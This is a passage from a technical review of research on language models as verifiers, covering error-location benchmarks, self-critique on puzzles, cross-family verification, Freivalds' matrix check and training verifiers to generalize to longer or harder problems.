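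But the number of calls can't explain why written checks did so much worse on correct traces, since they also use one call per step. GPT-4 must have rejected correct steps more often when it wrote out its reasoning. On the bracket task, rejecting about 8% of correct steps instead of about 1% would be enough to explain the difference, if the errors are independent. These false alarms also lower accuracy on faulty traces, because a "no" at step 2 gets no credit when the error is at step 5. This may have happened in logical deduction, where written checks passed none of the six correct traces and located only 11% of the errors.

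On the object-tracking task, by contrast, having the verifier write out its check raised the share of located errors from 63% to 92% and barely reduced accuracy on correct traces. The best way to prompt a verifier therefore depended on the task, even for the same model and traces of similar length.

Tyen and colleagues also used the verdicts only to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored the predictions with a weighted F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found. Labeling every trace wrong scores 78 out of 100. GPT-4, judging each step, scored between 76 and 86, so on this skewed data a user could learn little about the answer from its checks.

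### Repairing an error once its place is known

A model that can't find an error might still be able to fix one. To test this, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the labeled location of an error in its own trace, but no description of what was wrong. The model kept the steps before the error, generated up to eight new versions of the faulty step until one differed from the original, and then finished the trace as usual.

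Repairing the step at the known error location corrected between 18% of wrong answers (arithmetic and brackets) and 44% (tracking objects). Using a randomly chosen location corrected between 5% and 22%, so knowing the location clearly helped. "Can correct them" is still a generous description, since most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. This may be partly because the method repairs only one step, and the model can make a new mistake later in the trace.

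Repair also made up to 11% of the correct answers wrong, so whether it raises overall accuracy depends on how accurate the generator already is. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, on tracking objects, repair would raise a generator's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated verifiers that locate the error correctly only some of the time. On most tasks, the gains outweighed the losses once the verifier was right about 60% to 70% of the time, a level GPT-4 reached on only two of the five tasks.

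To see whether training could close the gap, Tyen and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model, on the labels from four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. Otter beat PaLM 2 Unicorn on four of the five tasks, for example by 33.6% to 11.0% on brackets, but this comparison uses Unicorn's scores from reading whole traces, its weakest method overall. Against Unicorn's best method on each task, Otter won on three and lost badly on two, with 37.7% to 55.7% on tracking objects and 6.0% to 38.0% on logical deduction. The training transferred to new tasks to some extent, but no trained model came near the 60% to 70% that repair requires. To get more training data, Tyen and colleagues labeled every step after the first mistake as incorrect, although some of those steps must have been correct.

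### The same traces in 2026

Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, do far better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested 16 models on BIG-Bench Mistake. The models included OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, a "thinking" version with reasoning training and an "instruct" version that answers more directly.

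| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, best method | Qwen3 instruct | Qwen3 thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with GPT-4's whole-trace scores, which makes the progress look larger than it was. With written checks, GPT-4 had already reached 90.7% on tracking objects, so o3's gain there is barely a point. On brackets and arithmetic, o3 roughly doubles even GPT-4's best result, and it did so without worked examples in the prompt.

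The Qwen3 pair comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. That training made no real difference on arithmetic and tracking objects, where traces average about five steps, but it added 20 to 48 points on the three tasks with longer traces. A plausible explanation is that a model answering directly can keep track of five steps but not twelve. But the 48 points on word sorting probably overstate the effect. The instruct model scored 2.8% there, while a model that never reported a mistake would score 11.3%, so failing to notice errors can't fully explain its low score. Reasoning training is also not enough by itself, since Llama-Nemotron-8B, another reasoning model, scored 1.4% on word sorting and 5.2% on deduction.

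On arithmetic, the remaining errors may come from the labels rather than the models. Six models, from a 14-billion-parameter one to o3, scored between 90.3% and 91.4%. If the models' own limits caused the errors, such different models would probably have more varied scores. At least 17 traces have a wrong answer but no labeled mistake, and a model that found a real error in each of them would lose 5.7 points.

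The retest gives only one combined score for each task, so readers cannot tell whether o3 still trades missed errors against false alarms as GPT-4 did. o3 could have scored its 82.7% on logical deduction while flagging an error in every correct trace. The dataset has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training.

Small models have improved as well. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-4B located 52% of the errors in BIG-Bench Mistake, about the same share as GPT-4 when it judged each step. They then identified a direction in the model's internal activations associated with noticing an error, by taking the average activations from runs in which the model recovered from an inserted mistake and subtracting the average from ordinary runs. Adding this direction while the model checked a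 trace raised the share of located errors to 56%. For this model, it also somewhat lowered accuracy on correct traces, so the old trade-off reappears even when the prompt stays the same.

### Why word sorting lags

Tyen and colleagues print one word-sorting trace, and it shows how debatable a label can be. The words are hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity. PaLM 2 goes through these steps:

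1. It notes each word's first letter and the letter's place in the alphabet: h is 8, p is 16 (twice) and c is 3.
2. It puts credulity first and hypochlorite second, with ponderosa and phone still undecided.
3. It looks at the second letters of those two, o (15) and h (8).
4. It puts phone before ponderosa and concludes: credulity < phone < ponderosa.
5. It answers: credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

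The trace's final answer is right, but the label marks step 4 as the first mistake because hypochlorite is missing from the list. The order given in step 4 is still true, as credulity comes before phone and phone before ponderosa, and hypochlorite reappears in the next step. Step 4 is therefore a mistake only if each step must carry the full list forward, rather than just be true and follow from earlier steps. A verifier that checks every letter correctly but doesn't require the full list could get no credit for this trace.

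Cases like this one may explain some of o3's shortfall, but the published totals don't show how much. At 64.3%, o3 missed 107 of the 300 sorting traces. Of the 300, 45 have a right answer, so at least 62 of the misses are on traces with wrong answers. Harmless omissions could still have caused some of those misses. If a trace drops a word at step 4, restores it at step 5 and swaps two words at step 8, the annotators would mark step 4. A verifier that reported step 8, where the answer became wrong, would be counted as wrong.

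The notation is another possible cause. The sorting traces use numbers in brackets for letters, question marks for undecided pairs and nested "subparts". For logical deduction, Tyen and colleagues replaced the question marks in the prompt's worked examples with words, because the original prompt often used them inconsistently and annotators would have struggled to tell whether a given one was a mistake. The printed sorting trace still has question marks. The annotators had guidelines for such cases, but the reasoning models in the retest had no worked examples from which to infer the convention.

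A model's score on this kind of test can depend heavily on its prompt. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the error in traces from a harder bracket task. It scored 63% with an ordinary prompt. They then trained a smaller model to write better prompts. Its early prompts told Gemini that it was an expert, while later ones gave it a strict procedure for auditing the brackets, and the score rose to 91% with no change to Gemini itself. Both figures are rough because the test had fewer than 50 problems.

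Part of the sorting gap does reflect the verifiers' ability. Within one family of reasoning models, von Recum and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with size, from 11.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 30.7% at 32 billion. Among the strongest models, however, performance on other tasks doesn't predict the sorting score. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on word sorting by 59.2% to 50.7%, but lost to it on brackets by 56.5% to 73.5%. This may be because the stronger models differ mostly in how they guess the annotators' convention. The 64.3% score is therefore not a reliable measure of how often o3 can correctly check a sorted list. Giving the models the annotators' guidelines, and having new annotators review the traces where o3 and the label disagree, would settle much of the question.

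### Other generators and longer traces

Every error in BIG-Bench Mistake comes from one 2023 model. Using a model's own errors is an advantage, because they seem to behave differently from errors that an experimenter inserts. von Recum and colleagues added wrong steps to reasoning models' own half-finished traces, on logic problems that all the models could normally solve. QwQ-32B, one of the stronger models, still reached the right answer 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. The smallest model did so 63% of the time after one and 46% after five.

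Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Without an inserted error, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. Selection could explain much of this difference, since inserted errors often fall on problems the model can solve, while its own errors cluster on problems it can't. Either way, a verifier that catches inserted errors may do worse on natural ones. The unstated corrections also complicate the idea that models can fix errors but not find them, because a model may detect an error without reporting it in its written verdict.

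The traces all come from one old generator, PaLM 2, and no longer resemble the ones people want to check. They run straight from the first step to the answer, whereas current reasoning models try an approach, backtrack and start again. A model may therefore retract a false statement from step 12 at step 15, which makes it unclear whether step 12 should count as the first error. Tyen and colleagues call their tasks artificial and unrealistic, a limitation they accepted to keep the labels unambiguous.

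Locating the first error still seems hard in traces from AI agents that use software tools, where the steps are less uniform. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of traces. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and these later errors are often easier to spot.

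## Tests of judging finished solutions to puzzles

Many users don't need a verifier to locate the first faulty step. Someone who wants a solved Sudoku only needs to know whether the finished grid is right. Puzzles seem ideal for this kind of outcome verification because their rules make a solution much easier to check than to find, though language models have often failed to benefit from that difference.

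### The gap between solving and checking

A finished Sudoku is correct if each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and the grid keeps the digits printed in the puzzle. In graph colouring, each point of a network must be given one of k colours so that no two connected points match, and checking a solution means looking at each connection once. Checking a set of values for a 3SAT formula means looking once at each clause, such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true".

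Finding a solution can take far longer than checking one. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all such formulas. No fast method is known for graph colouring or for Sudoku on grids of any size either. All three problems are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open on November 28, 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

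Lu and colleagues write that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve. For 3SAT, this is a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The disproof has no practical effect on puzzles, because the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

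These facts concern algorithms, and a language model may work differently. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a task's computational complexity should hardly affect the performance of a model that works mostly by approximate retrieval, meaning that it reproduces patterns resembling its training data. There would be no particular reason to expect such a model to be better at checking solutions than at finding them.

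### GPT-4 as a critic of its own solutions

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 instances of each of four puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The graph colouring instances used small networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Blocksworld problems, written in a standard planning format called STRIPS, require a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with disguised names. For example, an action might be called "succumb".

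The experiments compared three arrangements. In the first, GPT-4 proposed a solution and judged it in a separate query. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it received its own criticism along with all earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In the second, a program that is always right judged the solutions and reported errors. In the third, the program only decided when to stop, and GPT-4 received the original prompt each time with no feedback. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

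| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker, says only "wrong" | Exact checker, names first error | 15 plain retries | 25 plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three puzzles and raised it on Blocksworld, though by less than any setup with an exact checker. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from making many guesses and having a reliable checker, and that what the criticism says matters little. Their results support this on three of the puzzles. But on Blocksworld, GPT-4 reached 87% when told its first error, compared with 68% for the same number of plain retries, so criticism can help when the checker is right.

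They measured GPT-4's verdicts separately, on a larger pool of proposed solutions. The last column gives the accuracy of a verifier that rejects every solution.

| Puzzle | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
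| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The Blocksworld row contains a mistake, since its two error rates imply an accuracy of 82.4%. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution, and its accuracy was respectable only because a large share of the solutions were wrong. Five of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct (17%), compared with 24% of the whole pool, so a user would have done slightly better by picking a colouring at random.

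GPT-4's written criticisms help explain the failures. When criticising graph colourings, GPT-4 often mentioned connections that didn't exist and got the colours of points wrong. On Game of 24, it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. When Stechly and colleagues showed it only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but judged 79.1% of them to be correct.

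### Verifier gain across 37 models

GPT-4 is an old model, and testing it alone can't show whether it had trouble judging solutions in general or only its own. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine datasets included 1,000 instances each of 3SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication, along with mathematics, commonsense and science questions. They compared how models judged their own solutions, those from other models in the same family, and those from other families.

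The study's main measure is verifier gain, or the verifier's precision minus the generator's unaided accuracy. To test whether it predicts improvement, the study paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and let each generator make up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted a solution. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last one counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

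The correlation shows that verifier gain can rank generator-verifier pairs, but the actual improvement may be much smaller than the gain. Suppose a generator always solves one problem and never solves another, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Over both problems together, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so verifier gain is 32 points. But retrying doesn't improve accuracy, because the generator already solves the first problem, and on the second it retries until the verifier accepts a wrong solution. Retries help only on problems that the generator solves some of the time.

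Verifier gain also doesn't measure how rarely a verifier accepts solutions. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted five of 500 plans, of which three were correct. Its precision was therefore 60%, a gain of 39 points over the 21% of plans that were correct, though five acceptances are too few for a reliable estimate. The self-critique loop still solved no puzzles, because when a verifier rejects 97% of correct plans, the loop will usually run out of rounds before a correct plan is accepted.

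Even with these limits, the tests show that gains from verification were smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own solutions. They were lenient toward wrong solutions from their own family but accepted those from other families slightly less often.

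Lu and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that verifiers favor familiar reasoning. They converted solutions into numerical vectors that reflect their meaning, and found that the more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted. The second is that recent models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can notice, checking again will find few more.

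The phrase counts are weak evidence for the second explanation, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything and the four families differ in many other ways. Part of the pattern also arises because more accurate generators leave less room for improvement. A verifier can add at most 10 points to the accuracy of a generator that is right 90% of the time, and reasoning training raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average. This ceiling can't explain why training also made those models accept more of their own wrong solutions, but the next set of experiments suggests a reason.

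### Harder problems and stronger generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated a problem's difficulty from the strength of the model trying to solve it. They used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on mathematics, knowledge and language reasoning questions. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all the models, with 64 attempts per model.

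Verifiers accepted more correct solutions as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong ones followed no clear trend. This may be because, in their written checks, verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the proposed one, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. Of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, 39.1% contained such a mistake. Verifiers did worse than chance on hard language reasoning questions, some of which have only three possible answers. A verifier that chooses a wrong option will reject every correct solution and accept wrong solutions that chose the same option.

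The generator's strength mattered most when the solution was wrong. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi cite this drop. Weak models contradicted themselves or made basic arithmetic errors. Strong models more often missed a case early and then reasoned consistently from there, which left fewer visible signs of error.

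This offers another explanation for the results of Lu and colleagues. As training improves a model, its remaining errors become harder for any verifier to spot, including the model itself. When one of the strongest models judges solutions from other families, most come from weaker generators, whose errors are easier to catch. Some of the advantage of cross-family verification may therefore come from the generators being weaker. A fair test would compare a model's verdicts on its own solutions with its verdicts on those of an equally strong model from another family.

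Models that solved more problems were not always better verifiers. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored around 0.7 as verifiers, where 0.5 is chance. Two Qwen3 models with long reasoning caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, and they too had more trouble catching errors made by strong generators than by weak ones.

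Weak generators, however, can benefit a lot from a verifier. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both. Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of correct answers among the accepted solutions for each problem and then averaged those shares, so these figures avoid the distortion in the two-problem example above.

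### Checking a matrix product

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from verifiers on 3SAT, Sudoku and the two mathematics datasets than on matrix multiplication and knowledge questions. They attribute the difference among the synthetic tasks to how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one. They say matrix multiplication lacks this gap because there is no shortcut for checking a product. However, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a shortcut in the 1970s.

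Suppose someone claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. Freivalds' method picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and rejects C if the results differ. It never calculates AB. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], and the claimed product C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates rows. The true product has 50 in the last place. There are four possible choices of r:

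| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

One round catches the error half the time, and it catches any wrong product, of any size, at least half the time. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. If the other entries of r are held fixed, changing its j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes Dr, so at most one of the two values can make Dr zero and hide the error. After ten independent rounds, a wrong product survives with probability below 0.1%. The method never rejects a correct product, so it makes soundness errors but no completeness errors.

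Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while ten rounds of the Freivalds check take ten million. Faster methods of multiplying narrow this gap. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, partly checked by computer, that OpenAI released in November 2026. According to the proof, the work of multiplying n × n matrices exactly must grow at least roughly as n^2.25, while the work of a Freivalds check grows only as n², so no method of multiplying could close the gap.

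The shortcut saves little computation on the 4 × 4 matrices that Lu and colleagues used. The full product takes 64 multiplications and each round of checking takes 16, so four rounds take as many multiplications as redoing the product and can still miss an error 6% of the time. Their remark is therefore nearly right for their test, though it is wrong as a general claim about matrix products.

The puzzles were also small, which undermines the other half of the explanation. Each Sudoku had 12 empty cells out of 81, and in the printed example several rows are missing only one digit. Filling in such a grid may take less work than checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes. The 3SAT formulas had at most eight variables and eight clauses, too few for exponential solving time to matter. In the printed example, all six clauses are true whenever d is true, so half of all assignments solve it.

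A likelier reason for the difference is that some errors are easier to see than others. A wrong digit in a Sudoku usually repeats another in its row or column, and reading off the values in a 3SAT clause shows whether it fails, but a wrong entry in a matrix product looks like any other number until someone recalculates it. The verifiers in this study received a general instruction to evaluate a student's answer, with no mention of random columns, and the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that models often check an answer by solving the problem again. If they do this for matrix products, Freivalds' method does not affect their scores. A further experiment could test this by describing the method in the prompt and using larger matrices, for which it saves substantial computation.

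### Why the results on self-verification differ

Stechly and colleagues blame self-verification's failure mainly on false rejections, while Lu and colleagues blame false acceptances. Both errors could occur if the verifier solves the puzzle again and compares answers. A model that is bad at a puzzle will often reach a different answer the second time and reject a correct solution, while a strong model will tend to repeat its first answer and so accept it even when it is wrong. This explanation fits Game of 24 and mathematics better than graph colouring, where a correct solution need not match the verifier's own.

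The two studies also disagree about whether self-verification does harm or merely fails to help, and the design of the loop matters here. When GPT-4 rejected a solution, the prompt for its next attempt was full of its own faulty criticism, and if no attempt passed, the last one counted. If GPT-4 had instead made up to 15 independent attempts at each graph colouring puzzle, the same limit as in the loop, and judged them with the same error rates, it would have solved roughly 13% of the puzzles, slightly below the 16% it solved in one attempt. The actual loop solved 2%, so most of the loss seems to come from later guesses that were worse than the first. Stechly and colleagues also observe that the loop tended to reject good early answers and reach the limit on worse ones.

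Lu and colleagues used a retry scheme that passes no criticism to the generator, so a wrong verdict does much less harm. With it, self-verification gave the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models modest gains and the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models almost none. A developer who has only one model therefore has more reason to be careful about feeding its criticism back than about using its verdicts. Neither study found that a model's judgment of its own work could replace an exact checker.

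### Combining cheap and exact checks

When exact checks take many resources, a system can save them for doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, tried this on 4 × 4 Sudoku, though they checked individual moves rather than finished grids. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and another model, DeepSeek-Chat, estimated the probability that the digit was right. The system accepted moves with high scores, rejected those with low scores and sent the rest to a program that compared them with the puzzle's only solution.

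The user limits the share of wrong moves accepted without an exact check and the share of correct moves rejected without one. The system adjusts its two score thresholds to stay near these limits. It also sends a few randomly chosen high-confidence cases to the exact checker, since it could not otherwise detect errors in them.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Exact checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
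| Combined, both limits 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Combined, both limits 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Combined, both limits 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With both limits at 1%, the system solved almost as many puzzles as it did with an exact check on every move, and used 46% fewer exact checks. Even with every move checked exactly, more than half of the puzzles went unsolved. A cell has only four possible digits, so a generator that tried each in turn would solve every puzzle with the exact checker. The failures must therefore come from GPT-4o-mini's proposals and the number of tries it was allowed.

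For Sudoku the exercise is artificial, because running the program costs far less than asking DeepSeek-Chat. Kiyani and colleagues have in mind tasks where a person does the exact check by reading the answer. The saving then depends on how often the cheap verifier is confident, and it is confident least often on hard problems. On the hardest competition mathematics they tested, the combined system reached 60% accuracy with 2 exact checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8, so it saved less than a third of the exact checks.

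## Training experiments: longer problems, harder problems and new tasks

A verifier that does well on problems like those in its training data may have learned to check reasoning, or it may only recognize what good solutions to those problems look like. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by training a verifier on one set of problems and testing it on another. There is no theoretical guarantee that a verifier trained on short problems will work on long ones. The small model that Tyen and colleagues trained beat a prompted model on some new tasks and did much worse on others. Later experiments vary the length of the problems, their difficulty, or the task itself.

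### Longer word lists

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers for two tasks. The first is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" gives "hlaa". The second is to sort a list of words. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, generated the solutions, and the verifiers were fine-tuned from the same model. The training lists had two to four words and yielded about 50,000 solutions for last letters and 100,000 for sorting. The test lists had six words for last letters and five for sorting.

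A program generated the checks that the verifiers learned from. For the proposed order "apple, courage, cell", the check confirms that the answer contains the right words and that "a p p l e" comes before "c o u r a g e". It then finds that "c o u r a g e" should not come before "c e l l" and ends with "No". The check spells the words out because language models usually process text in chunks of several letters. At test time, the verifier generates 32 checks of its own for each solution and scores the solution by their average probability of "Yes".

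Using these scores to choose among many solutions raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, averaged over the two tasks. A perfect verifier would have done only slightly better, because the generator never produced a correct solution to most of the problems still unsolved. A trained classifier did clearly worse, and a verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check did about as well as the classifier. The improvement over the classifier therefore came from the written check, not from replacing a numerical score with a word.

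A plausible reason is that checking a five-word list takes only one more comparison of the same kind than checking a four-word list. A verifier that writes out its comparisons only has to add a line, while a classifier has to fit all of them into a single pass through the network. But the written checks also taught the verifier a complete and correct procedure, which the classifier never saw. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can extend a given procedure to slightly longer lists, but not that it would discover the procedure from right-or-wrong labels.

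The check also uses only the problem and the final answer, so it is much easier than finding the first faulty step in a sorting trace, where even o3 scored only 64.3%.

### Longer numbers and emptier grids

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained much smaller models, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, from scratch and without natural language. The same model proposes a step and then judges it. If it rejects the step, it tries again from the same point.

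In the multiplication task, the model rewrites an expression without changing its value. It might turn 47 × 23 + 0 into 47 × 20 + 141, and then into 47 × 0 + 1081, which gives the answer. A step to 47 × 20 + 131 would be wrong because it changes the value. In Sudoku, each step fills in some cells and is correct if it breaks no rules and changes no existing digits. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits and grids with up to 53 blanks. The harder tests used nine- or ten-digit numbers and grids with 54 to 62 blanks.

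Some models learned to give one verdict on the whole step, and others a separate verdict on each small calculation or cell. These are the results for the largest model, in percent. "Familiar" means the upper part of the training range, and "new" means beyond it.

| Task and check | Correct steps rejected: familiar | New | Wrong steps accepted: familiar | New | New problems solved: no checks | With checks |
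|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, one verdict | 13.9 | 86.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Multiplication, itemized | 7.0 | 18.3 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Sudoku, one verdict | 4.3 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 75.2 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Sudoku, itemized | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 28.3 | 0.7 | 8.2 |

With one or two extra digits, the single-verdict multiplication check rejected nearly every correct step. The itemized check did much better. Together with the word-list results, this suggests that a check made of small, repeated parts extends more easily to longer problems.

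In Sudoku, false rejections did not increase. A likely reason is that every grid has 81 cells, so the verifier applies the same rules to the same cells however many are blank. A ten-digit number, by contrast, has digits in positions that did not appear in the training data. However, the Sudoku verifiers accepted more wrong steps on the harder puzzles.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with unlimited retries, checking helps whenever the verifier's two error rates add up to less than 100%. The verifier then accepts a correct step more often than a wrong one, so the steps that pass are more often correct than the steps proposed. On long numbers, the single-verdict check's error rates add up to 87.7%, but it raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 1.3%. One reason is probably that the system stops checking after 64 proposals. Another is that this verifier always gives the same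 verdict on the same step, so a correct step that it rejects once will never pass.

The researchers then let the model return to an earlier state after four rejected proposals. This raised accuracy on the new Sudoku puzzles from 8.2% to 14.4% with the itemized check, but lowered it on the new multiplication problems from 9.4% to 7.2%. Errors are easier to see in a Sudoku grid than in a calculated number, as with finished puzzles.

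Reinforcement learning on final answers mostly made the verifiers more lenient. Within the upper training range, the single-verdict multiplication check went from rejecting 13.9% of correct steps to rejecting 1.1%, and from accepting 1.4% of wrong steps to accepting 9.3%. These changes, together with better proposals, raised accuracy from 76.7% to 81.1%. On longer numbers, false rejections fell from 86.4% to 39.3%, but false acceptances rose from 1.3% to 80.3%. After training, this verifier was therefore more likely to accept a wrong step on longer numbers than a correct one (80.3% versus 60.7%).

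Learning to check also made some models better at solving problems, even when they did no checking at test time. The smallest model's accuracy on numbers of up to five digits rose from 23.6% to 95.8% after it learned to give single verdicts. Extra training alone can't explain this, because the same model scored only 22.0% when it learned itemized checks instead. Accuracy on nine- and ten-digit numbers rose only from 1.0% to 3.7%.

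### From easy mathematics to hard mathematics

MATH is a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained verifiers on only levels 1 to 3 and used them on all five. They wanted to know whether people can supervise a model on problems they understand and rely on the verifier for harder ones.

With a generator of 34 billion parameters, also trained on the easy levels, the verifier reached 52.5% by choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem. The baseline, a majority vote that takes the most common answer without a verifier, reached at most 46.0% with 256 solutions. The difference in sample size probably doesn't explain the whole 6.5-point gap. Going from 16 to 256 solutions added 5.2 points to the majority vote, so at the same rate per doubling, going to 1,024 would add less than three points.

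The verifier also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained with this reward reached 34.0%. Sun, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned models of that size on solutions from all five levels, and the best of these reached 31.4%. In this case, a verifier trained on easy problems was at least as useful as worked solutions to the hard ones.

However, the study evaluates its verifiers mainly by the answers they help select, not by how accurately they judge steps. One of its selection methods combines the scores of solutions with the same answer, so a verifier that is only slightly better than chance on hard steps could still help select the right answer.

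Zhang and colleagues tested a bigger jump, training a verifier on school word problems and applying it to MATH. No program could write the checks for the training data, so Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them, given a correct solution for reference, and the researchers kept the checks with correct verdicts. Using the trained verifier to choose among 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6%. With only five solutions, it matched a classifier choosing among 32.

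Most of the transfer from school mathematics to other mathematics exams did not depend on written checks. On abstract algebra, the generator scored 37.9% alone, 50.0% with a classifier and 53.5% with written checks, so the classifier accounted for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained. On elementary mathematics, written checks scored only half a point higher than the classifier.

Some of the checks also contained errors that the final scores don't reflect. In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The proposed solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours but then divides 90 by 7.5, mixing minutes and hours. The written check catches this error, but it also marks the correct sum as a mistake and then repeats the same calculation as the correction. The overall verdict, that the solution was wrong, was still right, so the false alarm didn't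 affect the score.

### From formal logic to other reasoning

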